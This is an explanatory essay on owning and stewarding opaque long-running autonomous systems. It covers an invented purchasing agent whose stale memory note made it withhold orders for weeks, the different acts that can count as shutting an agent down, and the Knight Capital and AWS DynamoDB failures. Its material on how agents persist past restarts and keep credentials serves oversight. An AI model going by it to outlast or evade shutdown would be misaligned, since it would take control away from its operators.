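# Stewardship and ownership of long-running autonomous systems: how engineering teams govern behaviour they did not design and cannot fully read

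## What it means to own or to look after a running system

A long-running autonomous system is software that runs for months or years and acts without a person starting each action. Examples include share-trading programs, the controllers that manage a cloud provider's servers, and the language models that now handle part of a company's correspondence. Many are persistent processes, which run continuously or restart with the data they saved. Owning such a system means holding rights over it and paying for the damage it does. The people who look after it often did not build it, do not own it and cannot fully explain what it does.

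In this invented case, a wholesaler's purchasing team takes over an agent after a reorganisation. The agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. A scheduler starts it at two every morning. It reads the stock database, writes to suppliers about late deliveries and changes reorder quantities. The model runs on the servers of an AI company, which keeps the weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's output. Marta, who set up the agent, left in March. The team has her short script, a page of instructions to the model and a service account that still carries her permissions, but no runbook, which would tell an engineer on duty how to operate, repair or stop the system. It also has a notes file that the agent has added to almost every night for over a year. In June the warehouse runs out of packing tape, and someone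 notices that the agent has ordered nothing from the main supplier for five weeks. Nobody on the team knows why, and nobody is sure who may turn the agent off.

The company owns this agent in the lawyer's sense: it holds the rights to use, change, transfer or end it, together with liability for what it does. Engineers use "ownership" for something smaller, being the named team that answers for a service, and in that sense the purchasing team has owned the agent since the reorganisation. The team is also its operator, the people who run a system from day to day, who may be neither its maker nor its legal owner. Stewardship is a third thing. A steward, in the plain definition that the reference publisher EBSCO gives, takes care of something for someone else. Applied to software, stewardship is a duty to look after a system, and to answer for that care, without having designed it or holding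 full rights or control over it. (The European Union has made "steward" a legal category for some open-source software.)

### What an owner holds

Lawyers divide ownership into parts, and the standard list comes from A. M. Honoré's 1961 essay "Ownership". Honoré counted eleven "incidents" of full ownership, but a person can lack a few and still be the owner.

| Incident | What it amounts to | Who holds it for the purchasing agent |
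|---|---|---|
| Possession | Exclusive control of the thing | The team has the script and the notes; the AI company has the weights |
| Use | Using it for one's own ends | The team |
| Management | Deciding who uses it and how | The team, within limits that the IT department sets |
| Income | Keeping what it earns or saves | The company |
| Capital | Selling, altering or destroying it | The company for the script and notes; the AI company for the model |
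| Security | Keeping it unless one agrees to give it up | The company, for the script; the team has no such protection |
| Transmissibility | Passing it to a successor | The company |
| Absence of term | Holding it with no end date | The company for the script; access to the model ends when the AI company ends it |
| Prohibition of harmful use | Not letting it hurt others | The company in law, the team in practice |
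| Liability to execution | Losing it to creditors for a debt | The company |
| Residuarity | Getting back rights lent to others once they lapse | The company, though Marta's permissions never came back |

The team, then, has use and day-to-day management of the agent, partial possession, and the practical burden of preventing harm. It cannot decide how long the model lasts, and it has no claim to keep the agent or get rid of it. Residuarity is the entry that failed here. When a lease ends, the flat returns to the landlord automatically, but Marta's permissions stayed in an account that the agent uses every night.

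Honoré's list also mixes several kinds of legal relation. *'Standard Jural Relations of Ownership'* re-sorts it using the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's scheme of rights, privileges, powers and immunities, which correspond respectively to other people's duties, no-rights, liabilities and disabilities. A power here is the ability to change someone's legal position. Software adds a practical ability that contracts don't mention, which is having the password. The head of purchasing may have the authority to shut down the agent but not know how, while an engineer in IT could do it in a minute but lacks the authority.

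### How a system becomes opaque

A system is opaque when the people who look after it cannot reliably explain or predict its behaviour from its code, weights or records. The purchasing agent became opaque in four ways, beginning with Marta's departure.

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the code and its documentation are by-products. He called this knowledge a "theory", following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory of something when they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Someone with the theory of a program can say which part of the world each part of the code corresponds to, and why the code is as it is. They can also make changes to the program by seeing how a new demand resembles what it already does. Naur's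 case rests mostly on that last ability. He held that programmers can't reduce it to rules, any more than they could reduce recognising a face to rules, so they can't write it down for a successor.

Naur supported this with two examples. In the first, group B set out to extend a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) written by group A. B had the annotated code, much written discussion of the design, and A's personal advice. In several major cases, B still proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, ignoring facilities described at length in the documentation. A saw the mistake instantly and offered a simple fix. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible under the additions but was no longer effective. The second example was an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000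 lines. The producer's fault-finders, who had worked on it since the design stage, relied on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other document that would help them. Programmers at the installations had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly got stuck.

Naur based his account of the life and death of programs on this. A program lives while a team that has its theory controls it, and dies when that team dissolves. A dead program can go on running and producing useful results, so people notice its death only when someone wants a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By this account, the purchasing agent died in March and the team found out in June. To revive a program, a new team has to rebuild its theory, which Naur thought "strictly impossible" from documentation alone. He advised throwing the code away and letting the new team solve the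 problem afresh.

The compiler story is good evidence that documents carry over less than their writers hope. It is much weaker evidence that passing on a theory through documents is impossible. That claim depends on the philosophical argument about resemblance, and Naur himself granted that a new team will almost always have some knowledge from the old one. *Holding A Theory*, by codepoetics, objects that Naur's wording isolates each programmer with a theory that is their own property and can never be taken from them. The objection is fair to the wording, but the wording also fits the purchasing team's position rather well, since the company owned everything that went into the agent except Marta's theory.

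Engineers have lately returned to Naur because AI tools let a team ship code that no member ever had a theory of. The blogger zknill, in *Theory of a program*, applies Naur's passage on program death to current practice. Researchers speak of "cognitive debt", which *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026), an interview study, explains as a poorly developed theory in Naur's sense. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines it as the gap between what people understand about their software and what their work requires them to understand. Its study of practitioners' discussions found that they notice the gap when they have to change or explain code, which is where Naur said a program's death would show. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that no one person ever had to understand a whole system, and that a team needs only enough shared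 understanding to change it safely and answer for it. Work on repairing cognitive debt is at an early stage. Storey (2026), in *Cognitive Tours*, presents a web prototype in which people build guided paths through a system's user needs, design decisions, code and tests, with AI suggesting stops and people writing the explanation. Her demonstration is a tour of the tool itself, which shows how it works but cannot show whether it would revive a dead program.

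Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, is less worried about AI-written code. He accepts that engineers who use agents end up with a less detailed theory of their system, but argues that every theory has gaps, since few programmers could explain the operating system under their own code. He rejects about 80 per cent of his agents' output at a glance because it does not fit his picture of the system, and about a tenth ends up in the changes he submits. He also thinks that agents build their own theories, since their logs (records of what a system did and when, made as it runs) are full of hypotheses and tests. But agents cannot keep these theories, and start from nothing each time. His figures are one engineer's estimates of his own habits, and they depend on his having a picture of the system to check output against, which the purchasing team lacks.

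Even if Marta had stayed, she might have been puzzled, because the agent interacts with other programs. Suppose a forecasting program reads the reorder quantities and adjusts its forecasts, which the agent then reads. Each program may be clear, but the loop between them appears in neither one's code. Large companies have dealt with this for a long time. In ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Werner Vogels*, from 2006, Amazon's chief technology officer said that a single visit to the company's front page called more than 100 separate services. He had no simple answer for how to test such a system, short of building a second Amazon with the same machines and the same customers. He did not think of the whole as a deterministic system, and said approvingly that it had "many organic and emerging properties".

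A programmer reading Marta's script can see when the agent starts and which tools it has, but won't find the decision to stop ordering tape, which came from the model. Foster (2026) writes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." He compares an agent with a Kubernetes operator, a program that watches a group of servers and corrects them when they drift from a specified state. An operator may run unattended for years, but a developer wrote down in advance what it does in each situation. An agent built on a language model works out what to do at run time, from its goal, its memory and what it observes. Its disposition to do so comes from training and is stored in weights that nobody wrote and that the team could not interpret even if the AI company handed them over. Foster's is a position paper with no experiment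 behind it. He notes that the agent remains bound by its permissions, interfaces and computing budget, which is encouraging for the team because people can read and change permissions.

### What the agent has stored

The notes file is the remaining source of opacity, and the one that gets worse by itself. It is a form of persistent state, which is whatever outlasts a single run and affects the next: memory, credentials, scheduled jobs, files, permissions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents with persistent state. It calls an agent always-on if its current actions depend on things it stored earlier as well as on the present prompt or task. An agent qualifies, even if it runs only once a night, if it has an identity that survives restarts, keeps durable state that it can change, and uses that state in later actions. When the state has real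 consequences, the survey adds a requirement for temporal accountability, which means keeping a record of what information the system had, when it had it and why it acted. The record must be good enough to find and repair the damage if a stored item turns out to be wrong.

Suppose someone on the team opens the notes file and finds a line from February that reads, "If this supplier raises its price, hold orders until M. confirms." When the supplier raised its price in May, the agent wrote to Marta's old mailbox, and it has been holding orders ever since. Ding and colleagues propose six questions to ask about any stored item, and this note does badly on nearly all of them.

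- Authority: what permits the item to influence an action? Marta did, and she has left.
- Scope: for which users, tasks, tools or periods does it hold? She probably meant one negotiation, but the line has no limit in it.
- Mutability: can anyone revise it, replace it, lock it or let it expire? Anyone with the file can edit it. Nothing expires.
- Provenance: where did it come from, and through what changes? The agent condensed it from some emails and kept no link to them.
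- Recoverability: can anyone roll back the decisions it caused? Not five weeks of missing tape.
- Actionability: is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment? It reads like a remark and works as a rule.

Deleting the line might not be enough either, because summaries and search indexes made from a record can keep its content after the record is gone. Ding and colleagues found that memory systems often don't address this problem.

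They also coded 435 works by the stage of an item's life that each one deals with. Retrieval came up in 269 of them and writing in 200, against 88 for audit, 66 for forgetting and 27 for rollback. Of the six questions, authority came up least, in 72 works, and mutability most, in 160. No work in the set reported how often recovery from corrupted state succeeds or what resources it requires. The counts describe one collection, not the whole field, and the coding took judgement (a second coder, working blind on 236 works, agreed at 0.82 on stages and 0.74 on the six questions). Most of the search rounds looked specifically for work on governance and rollback, which reduces the concern that the searchers looked in the wrong place.

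Ding and colleagues' claim covers state that an agent keeps and acts on with consequences, which plainly includes the line about the supplier. A sceptic could say that researchers have their priorities right, since most agent memory is disposable and you can overwrite a bad preference. Ding and colleagues accept this for state that is disposable.

### A named owner or continuing care

Many engineers would readily say that the company's purchasing agent needs one named owner with the power to stop it. The slogan "You build it, you run it" comes from the same ACM Queue interview. Vogels said that by 2001 Amazon's site had become one huge application whose parts shared resources, so nobody clearly owned anything. Amazon broke it into services and gave each to a team that was fully responsible for it, from deciding what it should do to designing, building and operating it. Vogels said this made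 the services better because developers who ran their own software dealt with its failures and its customers every day.

If anything, opacity strengthens this position. People can stop an agent without understanding it, and the agent keeps acting while a committee looks for an explanation. When several teams share responsibility, each tends to expect another to act. The supplier who has lost five weeks of orders needs somebody to write to. The company also has a decent reason to switch the agent off if no one there will agree to be named as its owner.

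Naming someone as a system's owner does not give them knowledge of it or control over it. Vogels was describing teams that had scoped, designed and built what they ran, whereas the purchasing team only runs its agent. The company can enter the team leader in a register of agents this afternoon, but she will still have no theory of the system, no administrator's rights over the service account and no say over the model. When something next goes wrong, everybody will know whom to blame, but the agent will be no easier to stop. Vogels's evidence is also limited to an executive's account of his own company, with no comparison group.

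Advocates of stewardship argue that nobody fully controls or understands a system like this one, so a rule that holds that person responsible will either apply to nobody or single somebody out unfairly. On Naur's account, a program stays alive only while a team holds its theory and passes it to newcomers by working beside them, so handing over documents is never enough. The notes file also changes nightly, so the system somebody signed off in March is a different one by June. People therefore have a continuing duty to read what the agent has stored and delete what has lapsed, keep its permissions narrow, practise stopping it, and train a successor before the only person who knows the system leaves. This duty also applies to people who don't own the system, such as an operator, and it starts before anyone is harmed, whereas liability mostly arises afterwards.

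But a company that doesn't want to pay the supplier has good reason to call itself the system's steward rather than its owner. It can easily say that it takes care of the system, and when many people share that duty, the supplier may have no one to claim from. Purchasing looked after the orders, IT looked after the accounts, the AI company looked after the model, and each can show that it did its part.

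Management scholars have had a version of this argument about people. Agency theory treats managers as self-interested agents whose goals may diverge from the owners', and prescribes monitoring, boards and incentive pay. Stewardship theory treats them as trustworthy and committed to the organisation, and prescribes involvement and trust. Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson (1997), in *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management*, tried to reconcile the two by asking which psychological traits and situations make each description true. They warned that trusting a self-interested manager as a steward is like "turning the hen house over to the fox". *Stewardship theory* (2017) argues that the accountability of company boards matters as much under stewardship theory as under agency theory. Madison, Kellermanns and Munyon (2017), in *Coexisting Agency and Stewardship Governance in Family Firms*, tested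 the two approaches together with matched data from chief executives, family employees and other employees in 77 firms. Self-serving behaviour was highest where trust was high and monitoring low. They had predicted that it would be lowest under strict monitoring with little trust, but it was lowest where both were high, which was also where the firms performed best. Family firms differ greatly from teams that run software, and the result concerns the people who look after a system, not the software. Still, it counts against the assumption that a company must choose between holding its purchasing team to account and trusting it with the job.

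For the agent, that would mean a named person with tested permissions and paid hours for the reading and pruning. Without the permissions, that person can receive the supplier's complaints but can't release the orders on hold.

### Five things "shutdown" can mean

Supporters of either position want someone to be able to shut the agent down, but "shutting down" can mean at least five acts, which stop different things and need different people. Foster remarks that terminating an ordinary process is "simply an event", never a decision that anyone weighs. When an agent holds commitments and credentials, the choice of act matters a good deal. None of the five can undo an email already sent or an order already missed.

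Pausing a run is the mildest intervention. The loop halts with its memory, permissions and unfinished work intact, and someone can resume it. This suits a team that wants to investigate before deciding what to do. Pausing one run doesn't affect others, so the scheduler may still start the next one.

Ending a process removes the running program from the computer's memory. Anything it had not yet saved is lost, so the agent might have changed an order quantity without recording the change. The notes file and the schedule survive, so the agent will start again at two in the morning. This fits Ding and colleagues' definition of an always-on agent as one that can come back after an interruption with its identity and state.

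The team could instead revoke the agent's credentials, the passwords and keys it uses to reach the database and the mailbox. The process may keep running and producing text, but it can no longer use those keys to change anything outside itself. This is often the step that matters, but it is hard to do properly because someone has to know about every key, including any that Marta created and never listed. The accounts also usually belong to IT rather than the operator, and any other script that uses the same account stops too.

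An AI company withdraws a service when it stops offering the model, to one customer or to everybody, but keeps the weights. What happens to the purchasing agent then depends on a configuration default, the setting that applies when nobody chooses one. The agent stops if the default is to report an error. If the default is to switch to the provider's newer model, the agent continues from the same notes with different dispositions, and the team may not notice for a while.

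Deleting a model's weights is the only step that can be final, and only if every copy is deleted, including every checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from which someone could run the model again). The purchasing team could never do this, and neither could the AI company once outsiders had downloaded copies. Deletion would also be a poor way to deal with the packing tape, because the notes file, Marta's permissions and the two o'clock schedule would remain for whichever model the script called next.

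## Knight Capital, 2012: a forgotten function and no procedure for stopping it

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, one of its programs bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Unlike the wholesaler's purchasing team, Knight owned the program and the servers, and had the right to change or delete any line of the code. But it lacked an up-to-date understanding of that code and an agreed way to stop the program.

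The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC wrote it to establish which rules Knight had broken, so it contains little about what the engineers saw or thought that morning.

### A function with no way to stop

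The program, SMARS, was an order router. It took "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's trading platform and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other venues, depending on what was available there. If a customer wants 500 shares, the router might send out five child orders for 100 shares each. The system has to count the shares bought, or the router will keep buying after the customer has all 500.

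Power Peg was an old function inside SMARS that also sent child orders. While Knight used it, a counter added up the shares traded under each parent order, and the function stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but chose to leave the code on the servers that handled live orders. The SEC did not explain why Knight had built the function or why it kept the code. Programmers call unused code like this dead code, and they often leave it alone because deleting it takes work and might break something else. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), John Allspaw, an engineer who studies how organisations respond to failures, asked readers to raise a hand if they could list every active and inactive path through their own application, and he did not expect many to do so.

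In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code to use it for another application. This disconnected the counter from Power Peg, which nobody retested because nobody was using it. For the next seven years the servers held a function that could start sending orders but had no way to stop. It did no harm during that time because nothing called it.

### One flag with two meanings

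The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a scheme for small investors' orders, the Retail Liquidity Program, on 1 August 2012. The SEC had approved it on 3 July, which gave brokers four weeks before launch. Knight's engineers wrote new code for SMARS to handle these orders, and meant it to replace Power Peg.

They also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Setting it to "yes" would now send an order to the new code. This was safe as long as they removed Power Peg from every server before the first flagged order arrived.

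From 27 July Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, so the flag had its new meaning on seven and its old meaning on the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check releases to SMARS and had no written procedure for them, although other groups in the company had written procedures.

Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. At 8:01 a.m., as SMARS processed some early orders for the new scheme, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of staff. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they came in. Nobody acted on them before the opening, or used them later when the team was looking for the cause, even though they named it.

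In his Kitchen Soap post, Allspaw responded to harsh judgments of this by noting that engineers everywhere get automated messages that they take for normal noise. He asked whether Knight's system had sent such emails before, and whether the people on the list trusted them. The wording can't have helped, since anyone who still remembered Power Peg might have been reassured to read that it was disabled.

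At 9:30 the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent out child orders in rapid sequence for each parent order, however many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but nothing passed that information to SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced the following result.

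| | Total in the SEC's order | Average per minute | Average per customer order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executions (completed trades) | over 4 million | about 89,000 | about 19,000 |
| Shares | over 397 million | about 8.8 million | about 1.9 million |
| Loss | over $460 million | about $10.2 million | about $2.2 million |

Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman, in *Preventing Crashes*, also put the loss at about $10 million a minute. This is an average, because Knight took the loss when it got rid of the shares rather than minute by minute. By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock in 80 companies and had a short position of about $3.15 billion in another 74.

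### The rollback

Knight's technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They knew that SMARS had just received new code, and in one of several attempted repairs they removed that code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders kept arriving, and the flag now activated Power Peg again on those servers, so all eight had the fault.

A rollback, or return to an earlier version, restores the code but not the conditions in which that code was safe. The old version of SMARS had been harmless for years, presumably because no orders arrived with the flag set. By August, flagged orders were arriving, and the old code still treated the flag as the signal for Power Peg. The rollback would probably have been safe if the team had blocked flagged orders first. They could also have left the seven servers alone and disconnected the eighth, but only if they had known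 that the eighth was different.

Allspaw defended the decision to roll back, arguing that engineers who see trouble just after a release will naturally think of returning to the last version that worked. He is right. The SEC's main complaint about the response was instead that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The SEC did not estimate how much of the loss resulted from the rollback, or explain who finally stopped the orders and how.

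A team can disconnect a router from the market without first finding the fault, much as it can revoke an agent's credentials. But someone has to notice that the company is acquiring shares it has no reason to hold, and that person needs the authority to cut off a system that is also serving customers.

At the opening, senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily put several kinds of holdings, including trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to anything that would block an order, and Knight's unwanted positions eventually came to more than 3,000 times that amount. Because the account mixed holdings from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring tool, PMON, depended on a person watching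 it. It did not display the limits, so the viewer had to know them already, and it fell behind and became inaccurate when trading was heavy.

Knight checked orders entering SMARS but had no adequate check on the orders leaving it, such as a comparison of outgoing orders with incoming ones. A price cap did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction. Knight could build automatic stops, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but SMARS was configured to keep trading by default.

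### A duty to be able to stop

The SEC charged Knight under its market access rule, adopted in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to the exchanges. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. The rule requires a broker to have controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders and any order that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. The broker must describe these controls in writing and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

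None of the provisions the SEC cited mentions an off switch, but a limit that blocks orders is a means of stopping a system. The SEC also read the broader duty to manage risk as covering what staff should do when a system malfunctions. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to other brokers, drew the same lesson and included controls that halt a system when its own behaviour becomes abnormal.

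The SEC dated Knight's breach from 14 July 2011 at the latest, more than a year before the accident. The duty resembles stewardship in that it applied before any harm occurred, though the SEC brought its case only after the loss. Allspaw objected that people interpret phrases such as "reasonably designed" in light of the outcome, so Knight's controls would have counted as adequate the day before the accident. A commenter on the post, signing as JC, replied that the SEC had asked years earlier for limits at the point where orders leave for the market. JC has the stronger argument on exposure, because nobody needs hindsight to see that a limit which blocks nothing is not a control. Allspaw's objection is stronger against the SEC's remark that a simple double-check of the release could have prevented the whole accident. A double-check could have caught the mistake Knight made, but it would not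 have caught every other mistake Knight might have made.

Stopping a system also takes practice. *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) describes a much better prepared firm, Tyler Capital in London. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both transatlantic cables through which the firm monitored its trading system in Illinois. The system kept trading because its server was in the exchange's own data centre. After an automated alert reached the firm, the head of trading followed the firm's prepared procedure and used the kill switch, which cancels a firm's outstanding orders. This took almost 30 minutes. Nothing was wrong with the trades, and Min and Borch expect that most firms would react much faster to a critical failure. Still, at Knight's average rate, a firm would lose over $300 million in 30 minutes. Min and Borch conclude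 that fast human procedures need automated ones as backup.

Since 2018, when the MiFID II directive took effect, European law has required firms that trade by algorithm to have controls against erroneous orders. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* notes that regulators also expect firms to be able to pause trading immediately in an emergency. It criticises such rules for assuming that one firm's error leads directly to trouble in the market. Min and Borch's account of the "Flash Crash" of May 2010 gives some support to this criticism. Many firms' systems stopped trading because their data looked unreliable. This was prudent for each firm, but it left fewer buyers and pushed prices down further.

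People who stop a system can also be criticised. Allspaw (2019) compared Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which found a fault in its own systems in July 2015 and chose to halt trading for about three hours. Its president announced the halt on live television and took responsibility. Allspaw and three colleagues wrote to the *New York Times* to praise the decision, but the paper rejected their letter and ran a piece calling the exchange bumbling and irrelevant. Three years earlier, commentators had called Knight reckless for not halting. An engineer with no written authority to disconnect a router could reasonably fear criticism for either choice.

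### What ownership settled

Nobody disputed that the router was Knight's, so Knight bore the loss on the unwanted shares. It came close to bankruptcy, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight's own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and a rival, Getco, was among the firms that helped to rescue it. The two combined in 2013. The SEC censured Knight, fined it $12 million and made it hire an independent consultant to review its software releases, exposure limits and incident response.

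Knight's clear ownership did less for people outside the firm. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than ten per cent while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume. Some other traders got worse prices as a result, and some got better ones. The fine went to the US Treasury rather than to the traders who got worse prices.

The prospect of losing the company is about as strong an incentive as an owner can have, but neither that nor the rule's demand for a named person at the top led anyone to look at Power Peg. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate saying that Knight had "processes" to comply, when it should have said that Knight's controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying the right thing. Eight senior employees had signed a report to him with a similar error.

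The work behind those signatures was superficial. Knight's first assessment under the rule mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Its written description of its systems omitted one trading desk until July 2012. That desk had cost Knight nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when it kept using data from a weekend test after real trading began on Monday. Knight restricted that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not broadly examine whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

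Anyone at Knight could have said who owned SMARS, but the SEC's account mentions nobody who was responsible for knowing that Power Peg was still in it.

### Code that people could have read

Power Peg was ordinary code. Whoever understood it in 2003 may have left or forgotten, the loss that Naur described, but an engineer who opened the file or ran a test in 2005 could have found that it no longer stopped. Knight's failure is therefore good evidence about neglect, but not about how to look after a system that stays opaque however carefully people read it.

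Trading firms now have such systems. Borch's *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* draws on 213 interviews to describe a shift from rules that people write to strategies that machine learning generates. The University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), announcing his book on the subject, describes some of these systems as increasingly opaque even to their designers.

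Only some of the SEC's remedies require someone to read the program. A second technician can confirm that eight servers hold the same machine-learning model without knowing what the model will do. A limit on exposure, or a count of orders in and orders out, works even on a program that nobody understands. But a router is easy to check from outside, because the shares it buys should add up to the shares customers ordered. The wholesaler's purchasing team could not have used a sum like this to discover that its agent was wrong to hold back the tape.

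## Amazon Web Services, 2025: automation its own engineers had to switch off

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power, storage and databases. Late on 19 October 2025, two copies of one of its programs got out of step and together deleted the internet address of DynamoDB, a database service, in the northern Virginia region. New connections failed because programs could not find the database. Prime streaming and Amazon Music had outages, and the messenger Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS restored the address in just over two and a half hours, but took until the next afternoon to deal with the consequences. Meanwhile, its engineers switched the program off in every region.

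These engineers closely resembled the owners Vogels described in 2006, who run what they build. One small group within the DynamoDB team was responsible for the program. They could read its code and had the authority to stop it, an authority that nobody at Knight Capital clearly had.

The main public account is AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, added a good deal of detail in a talk at the company's re:Invent conference, and Kazuya posted a machine-made transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Both accounts come from the company whose service failed, but Howard admitted that two phrases in the written summary, "unusual delays" and "inconsistent state", were too vague and explained what they meant.

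### How a program finds the database

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory. To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up the database's name in DNS and uses the numerical address it returns. If DNS returns no address, the program cannot connect, even if the database is working.

AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB, which has hundreds of load balancers in each region to distribute incoming requests among its servers. The records have to change whenever engineers add servers or a load balancer fails, so AWS automated the work and split it between two components. The Planner checks the condition and capacity of the load balancers and writes a plan, a file listing which of them should receive traffic and in what proportions. The Enactor applies the latest plan through Route 53, AWS's DNS service.

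AWS runs three copies of the Enactor, all doing the same work, in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue if one fails. To make the system easier to reason about, the team added a lock that lets only one copy at a time change a given address, while the others wait and try again. Each new plan goes into DNS beside the old ones, and a pointer at the top determines which plan is in force. Engineers can therefore undo a change by moving the pointer back. Because old plans pile up, each Enactor deletes those much older than the one it has just applied.

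### The race between two workers

This fault was a race condition, which means it depended on the order of events. The table shows how it happened with two copies of the Enactor, A and B. The plan numbers are illustrative, like those in Howard's talk.

| Step | Worker A | Worker B | Plan in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the one in force, which it is | Picks up plan 110 too, and gets the lock first | 109, then 110 |
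| 2 | Fails to get the lock, waits, tries again and fails again | Applies newer plans as the Planner writes them | 111 to 144 |
| 3 | Still has plan 110 waiting | Applies plan 145 everywhere and starts deleting much older plans | 145 |
| 4 | Gets the lock and applies plan 110 | Continues the clean-up | 110 |
| 5 | Has finished with this address | Deletes plan 110 because it is so old | None |
| 6 | Cannot apply plan 146 | Cannot apply plan 146 either | None |

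A checked the age of its plan only once, at the start, and by step 4 the result was long out of date. The team had judged it harmless for a worker to put back a slightly old plan, because the next update would replace it. They had not imagined a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it while it was in use.

The deletion alone would have caused a short, severe outage, since the workers were still running and new plans were still arriving. But each update also had to save the plan it replaced, in case someone wanted to roll back, and the software made both changes or neither. With no plan in force there was nothing to save, so every update failed. The provision for a rollback therefore kept the automation from repairing the empty record. Rollback had also worsened the failure at Knight Capital, where performing one spread the fault to healthy servers.

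The blog Surfing Complexity (2025) lists the features that combined to cause the failure: several Enactors, a lock, a clean-up process, all-or-nothing updates and a way to roll back. AWS had added each one to make the system more reliable or easier to manage. As the blog says, they all sound like good design decisions, at least when considered individually.

### Fifty minutes to a diagnosis

DynamoDB's address disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified DNS as the source of the problem by 12:38 a.m., restored some internal tools and connections by 1:15, and restored all the addresses by 2:25. Customers regained access over the next 15 minutes, because other machines on the internet had temporarily stored the answer that no address existed.

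Howard described what slowed the team down. Hundreds of alarms went off for his group alone, and it took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. Every DNS record had a long machine-generated identifier, which was hard for tired people to work with at midnight. The team had practised for times when the system could make no progress, but many of their recovery tools relied on the Enactor, the part that had broken.

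Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described much the same problem in factories and cockpits. She argued that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves people the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, which tend to be rare, difficult and badly supported. Skills also fade without use, so someone who has watched a machine for years may be a beginner again when something goes wrong and they have to take over. She warned that "a proliferation of flashing red lights will confuse rather than help", and that operators who rely on computer displays are in difficulty if the displays fail in an emergency.

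The alarms and the broken tools fit her account closely. Her claim about fading skills has less support here. Neither the summary nor Howard's talk suggests that the engineers had forgotten how DNS worked, and a diagnosis in 50 minutes, in the middle of the night, does not suggest that they were beginners. Their difficulties came from tools and identifiers designed for machines. Her point that automation can hide a developing fault also does not apply to the outage itself, which everyone noticed at once.

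The logs were of limited help because engineers had added lines to them over the years for whatever problem was at hand, so they did not form a complete record of which worker did what, and when. Afterwards the team gave log files from three systems to Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, and asked it for the sequence of events. It identified a failure at 11:49:33. The outage had begun at 11:48, so this failure was an effect of the fault, but it showed the engineers where to look.

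### A queue with no recovery procedure

A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager manages the physical machines that run AWS's virtual servers, sold as EC2. It keeps a lease on each machine, a time-limited record that the machine is under its control, and renews it every few minutes. Renewals depend on the DynamoDB database, so leases gradually ran out while the database was unreachable. Virtual servers already running carried on, but AWS could not place new ones on a machine without a lease.

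When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the manager began renewing a huge number of leases at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that it can process 100 requests a minute and that a request lapses after five minutes. It can clear a queue of 500 in time, but in a queue of 5,000, most requests lapse before the manager reaches them and rejoin the queue as new requests. The manager is then fully occupied but makes no progress. Engineers call this congestive collapse, and it can continue long after the original fault has gone.

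AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. The engineers tried several fixes carefully, since a mistake could have made matters worse. At 4:14 they began limiting incoming work and restarting the manager's host machines a few at a time, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 the manager had leases on every machine in the region.

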